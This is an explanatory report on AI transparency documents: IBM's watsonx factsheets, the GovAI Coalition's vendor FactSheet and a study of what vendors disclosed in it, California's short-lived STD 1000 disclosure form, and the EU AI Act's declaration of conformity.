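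A factsheet also covers only part of a service. According to IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case*, the software tracks individual items, such as a machine learning model or a prompt template (a reusable instruction to a large language model), and groups them by the business problem they are meant to solve. This group is the closest equivalent to a FactSheet for a service. AI agents have their own pages in a different part of watsonx.governance.

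With the software, companies that rent a language model do the documenting themselves, whereas the original idea was for the supplier to do it. An insurer that uses another firm's model to summarize claims, for example, can record its prompt, settings and test results. The factsheet identifies the underlying model by name and provider, but the insurer still depends on that provider for facts about the training data.

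### Internal control or information for customers?

IBM's documentation describes a tool mainly for a company's own staff. In the typical process it outlines, a business manager requests a model, a developer builds it, a validator tests it, and various people check that it follows "corporate protocols". IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* adds a risk officer and the engineers who put the model into operation. The people the model affects have no role. In IBM's worked example, an invented bank uses factsheets to track models for marketing its investment products. Its analysts, data scientists and engineers use the software, but its customers never see a factsheet.

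The focus on staff makes sense given the 2019 study, which found that producers knew what to write when they knew who their readers were and what criteria those readers used. A bank's validator is such a reader and, unlike most customers, can refuse to approve a model until the developer supplies a missing test. A company can also add its own required fields, as IBM's *Adding custom facts to a factsheet* explains. That should make the company's models easier to compare with each other, but not with other companies' models.

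A factsheet stays in the company's inventory until somebody exports it, so outsiders can see it only if the company chooses to share it. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* calls factsheets "nutritional labels" for models and says that users can download them or send them to stakeholders and auditors. An auditor may learn a great deal from a factsheet, but the comparison with food labels is less apt, because a food label is on the package for every shopper to read.

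IBM itself supplies AI models, and its watsonx documentation has pages for developers choosing among them. The index to that documentation, *SSYOK8*, lists documents that IBM calls model cards for three of its own models that convert text into numbers for searching.

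## Government use: purchasing forms and the EU declaration of conformity

In 2023, staff at the City of San José in California asked companies how their AI products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Other public agencies had the same experience, and about 50 of them met that November and started what became the GovAI Coalition. On March 13, 2024, the coalition published the AI FactSheet, a form for vendors to complete when they sell AI to governments.

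*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that wanted to compare bids for translation software, but one vendor said its accuracy figure was proprietary. Polsky and Doty, who worked for San José, argue that agencies have more power when they act together. Companies don't want to build a different product for each city, and a single form saves them from answering every customer separately. The coalition also wrote model contract clauses that require a vendor to complete the FactSheet and keep it accurate. The IBM team had counted on pressure from buyers, and the coalition organized it.

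### The GovAI FactSheet

A footnote in the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* describes the template as "heavily inspired" by IBM's FactSheets project. The form has 23 entries, and many of them match the Object Detector's FactSheet, including training data, test data, performance, bias, robustness and the conditions in which the system does badly. The coalition added questions that matter to a public buyer:

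- Did the vendor obtain all the training data legally?
- How often does it update the model, and can a customer stay on the old version?
- Has the vendor or an independent party studied the system's bias or accuracy, and can the city see the results?
- How can the city report bias or poor performance?
- Can people with disabilities use the system?

Several of these fill gaps in IBM's 2020 template. But the question about reporting problems is narrower than the redress question in IBM's 2019 questionnaire, because it concerns complaints from the city and its partners rather than from residents the system has treated unfairly.

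The coalition left out domain shift, which had its own entry in the Object Detector's FactSheet. This is unfortunate because vendors often sell the same system to many cities, and a program trained on one city's records to review building permits may do worse in a city with different rules. A vendor could mention this under test data or poor conditions, but no question covers it directly.

The form comes with a completed example, in which an invented company gives answers adapted from IBM's FactSheet for an audio classifier. The example includes real test results, but some other answers are poor models. The company says it tested its system in "X,Y,Z conditions", without naming them. It offers a third-party study on request, although the question asks for the methodology and results. It also promises reports on the system's "impact on transit performance", which is irrelevant to a program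 that classifies sounds. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, a copy of the form from March 2025, repeats the transit answer in its example.

The GovAI Coalition had over 850 member agencies and more than 50 submitted FactSheets by August 2025, according to its slides (2025). Membership doesn't show that an agency uses the form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher estimate of use from a 2024 article, with hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations, but its own collection of forms submitted to the coalition by October 2025 contains only 39. Vendors can also send forms straight to an agency, so the true number of completed forms is probably higher than either count of submissions.

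### What vendors disclosed

Kuehnert and colleagues read the 39 forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two researchers scored the forms independently, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and settled disagreements by discussion. They gave a 1 for little or no relevant information, a 2 for partial information and a 3 for specific information.

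| Subject | Scores for the 39 forms | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the top score | A clear description of the task, such as helping staff process permits |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and the remaining 7 the top one | Data "collected with proprietary methods" |
| Performance tests | 21 or 22 got the lowest score (the paper gives both numbers) and none the top one | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" |
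| Governance | Most got the lowest score | Blank fields, broken links, or a process still "in progress" |

Of the 21 forms without performance results, 18 named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. The vendors that did give numbers had not used public test data, so a city could not compare their results. One vendor was unusually frank in reporting precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but it didn't explain how it had run the test. Another reported that its product cut the time for writing reports by 70% to 90%, which is useful to a busy department but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

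Unlike IBM's fictitious fingerprint company, none of these vendors published error rates on a named public test set, even though their customers were governments.

The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors knew that the coalition might publish their answers in a searchable registry, and some treated the form as advertising. One wanted "any exposure, especially for small companies". Vendors also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws and learn their methods, such as how they write instructions for a language model, which they regarded as their main advantage. Finally, many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. Some proposed a list of common models to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT".

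These reasons justify some omissions better than others. A vendor that builds on GPT-4 can't describe GPT-4's training data, but it can test its own chatbot and publish the results without revealing how it writes its prompts. The study doesn't show whether the vendors that gave no results had run no tests, had poor results or saw no reason to share good ones.

Agencies wanted different things from the form. One official told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve a problem. Another always thought about training data, because of the risk to women and people of color. Vendors and agencies said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Many agencies therefore rely on outside certificates such as SOC 2, which cover a company's general practices but not whether its model is accurate or biased. The coalition's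 own review doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly checks that a form is complete.

The study is good evidence of how little these 39 forms contain, but weaker evidence about other vendors. The people interviewed had chosen to take part in an effort to increase disclosure, and Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that companies outside that effort may face different incentives. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. They also depend on the researchers' decisions about which of the form's questions matched each part of the rubric.

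The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a compulsory or confidential form would get better answers. Some forms in the sample had restricted access. Comparing these with the public ones would have roughly tested the vendors' explanation about competitors, but the paper reports only combined scores.

### A form to start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should stop treating the FactSheet as an assessment of quality and use it to start a dialogue. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask who the reviewers are, what they look for and how often they overrule the system. The researchers also recommend independent audits, trial runs and exchanges between governments that have bought the same product. They advise the coalition against certifying vendors based on FactSheets alone.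 TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, similarly advises vendors to write enough to show that they can have a serious conversation later.

Talking with vendors is sensible advice for an agency whose staff know what to ask. The evidence that it works is weaker than the evidence about the forms. It comes from what participants told the researchers, including one official who said that a vendor gave an honest, imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers did not follow purchases from the first form to the final decision, so they can't show that dialogue led to better choices.

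Relying on dialogue also loses much of the advantage of a common form. A small city may have nobody to ask the follow-up questions. If a large city gets good answers in a meeting, other cities won't see them unless somebody adds them to the FactSheet. The vendor's incentive to answer is strongest before it has the contract, so an agency that leaves the difficult questions until later may have lost its leverage.

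The coalition's contract clauses could help here only if the answers are specific. A city could hold a vendor to a claim of 90% accuracy on a stated test, but would struggle to prove that a claim of "high accuracy" was false.

### California's form

California's state government made its own factsheet compulsory in 2024 and abolished it less than a year later. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered new purchasing rules for generative AI. Guidelines from the State of California (2024) required bidders to complete a disclosure form, STD 1000, starting April 30, 2024.

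The July 2024 version of the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) has only six questions. Five cover the model's name and version and the product's owner, description, uses and subject area. In the sixth, the vendor is asked to explain how the system "is not adversely affecting" decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and health care, which is a leading question because it presupposes that there is no harm. None of the questions covers training data, test results or known errors. Despite its similar name, the form doesn't credit IBM or the GovAI Coalition, and there is no evidence that it is based on either one's work.

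California also used its form differently. According to the California Department of General Services' July 2024 bulletin, *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)*, bidders for almost any product with a technology component had to return the form, including sellers of networked printers and refrigerators with software. Purchasing staff then sent only the likely winner's form to the department's chief information officer, who assessed the risk, so the form wasn't meant for comparing the risks of competing products. Bidders couldn't change their answers after submitting them, so the form wasn't a conversation starter either.

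A bidder that didn't submit the form faced disqualification, and a contractor that hid its use of generative AI could lose the contract. But Industry Insider's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates* reported that officials at a vendor forum said they would not use the form to disqualify anyone. The officials presumably meant that disclosing AI use would not rule a company out, although the state reserved the right to reject bids that carried too much risk.

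The State of California's toolkit for buyers kept completed forms confidential, so vendors had less reason to worry about competitors than they did with the GovAI form. The state did not ask for test results, so the forms don't show whether vendors would have answered more frankly about testing.

California retired the form on February 20, 2025. A vendor now must notify the state in writing only if it will supply generative AI or use it in a way that "materially impacts" a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. Under the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), the agency's chief information officer then assesses the risk. The state's standard contracts also include terms on generative AI, and the state adds special terms when it judges the risk to be moderate or high.

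The state gave no reason for the change in either document announcing it, the California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2025) and the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025). The new contract terms were part of the original plan. The 2024 guidelines were meant to be temporary, and according to the toolkit, standard terms would follow from January 2025, after a year of trials. The California Department of General Services (2024) also gave vendors until December 19, 2024, to comment on a draft. But the state could have kept the form alongside the new terms, and it is unclear why it didn't.

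Buyers may get some of the missing information from public disclosures. The California Department of Technology points to AB 2013, a state law that requires public disclosure of the data used to train generative models, including summaries of the datasets and their sources. These disclosures could help vendors who build on another company's model and can't answer questions about its training data.

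At least one department still has its own form. In the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025), contractors describe their work, the part of it the AI will handle and the data the AI will use. The form has no question about how often the AI's output is wrong. In the department's sample answers, an invented company provides drug counseling to people in prison and uses AI to draft treatment plans from their medical histories.

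California may also be returning to written assurances from vendors. Mondaq's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* describes a later order that gave officials 120 days to develop new certifications. Companies that want to do business with the state would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against harms such as biased models.

### The EU declaration of conformity

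The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a declaration of conformity for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring, education or policing. Others are part of products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 47 of the Act makes the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, responsible for the declaration. A named person signs on the provider's behalf. The provider must keep the document up to date and available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

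The declaration briefly identifies the system and the provider, states that the system complies with the Act and lists any technical standards used. If the system processes personal data, the provider also declares that it complies with EU data protection law. The statement of compliance with the Act covers legal requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

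A customer would learn very little about a system from the EU declaration of conformity, because it doesn't have to include any test results. The information IBM wanted in a FactSheet is in other documents that the AI Act requires. Technical documentation for the authorities describes the training data and tests. The instructions for organizations that use the system are the closest equivalent to a FactSheet. They include the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

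Under Article 43, providers can often assess their own systems. The company behind a program that ranks job applicants, for example, checks the program itself and then signs the declaration. Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, may do so only if they fully apply officially recognized standards or specifications. Otherwise an independent organization, called a notified body, must assess the system. AI in a medical device or other regulated product goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

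IBM's fictitious fingerprint lock would probably not need a declaration. It only confirms that people are who they claim to be, and the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that do only that.

| | GovAI FactSheet | EU declaration of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding if an agency puts it in a contract or makes it a condition of bidding | Required by law for every high-risk system |
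| Required standards | None, since any answer completes the form | The Act's requirements, with recognized technical standards as one way to meet them |
| Audience | Public buyers, and anyone who can see the registry | Mainly regulators, though a public database will hold copies for many systems |
| Penalties | Whatever the contract provides | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower) |

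The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, unlike the NIST limits for fingerprint systems. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a recognized standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, but the company with the hiring program may sign its declaration without using one.

The European Commission argued for postponing the rules mainly because those standards were late. An amendment moved the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and for duties on AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No provider has yet had to sign a declaration under the Act, so there is no evidence of how truthful or useful these documents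 will be.

The IBM team wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first because there were no agreed standards to declare conformity with. The EU made its declaration compulsory before it had such standards. This similarity does not show that either drew on the other's work, since EU product law had used declarations of conformity for decades before IBM's proposal, and the AI Act does not mention FactSheets.
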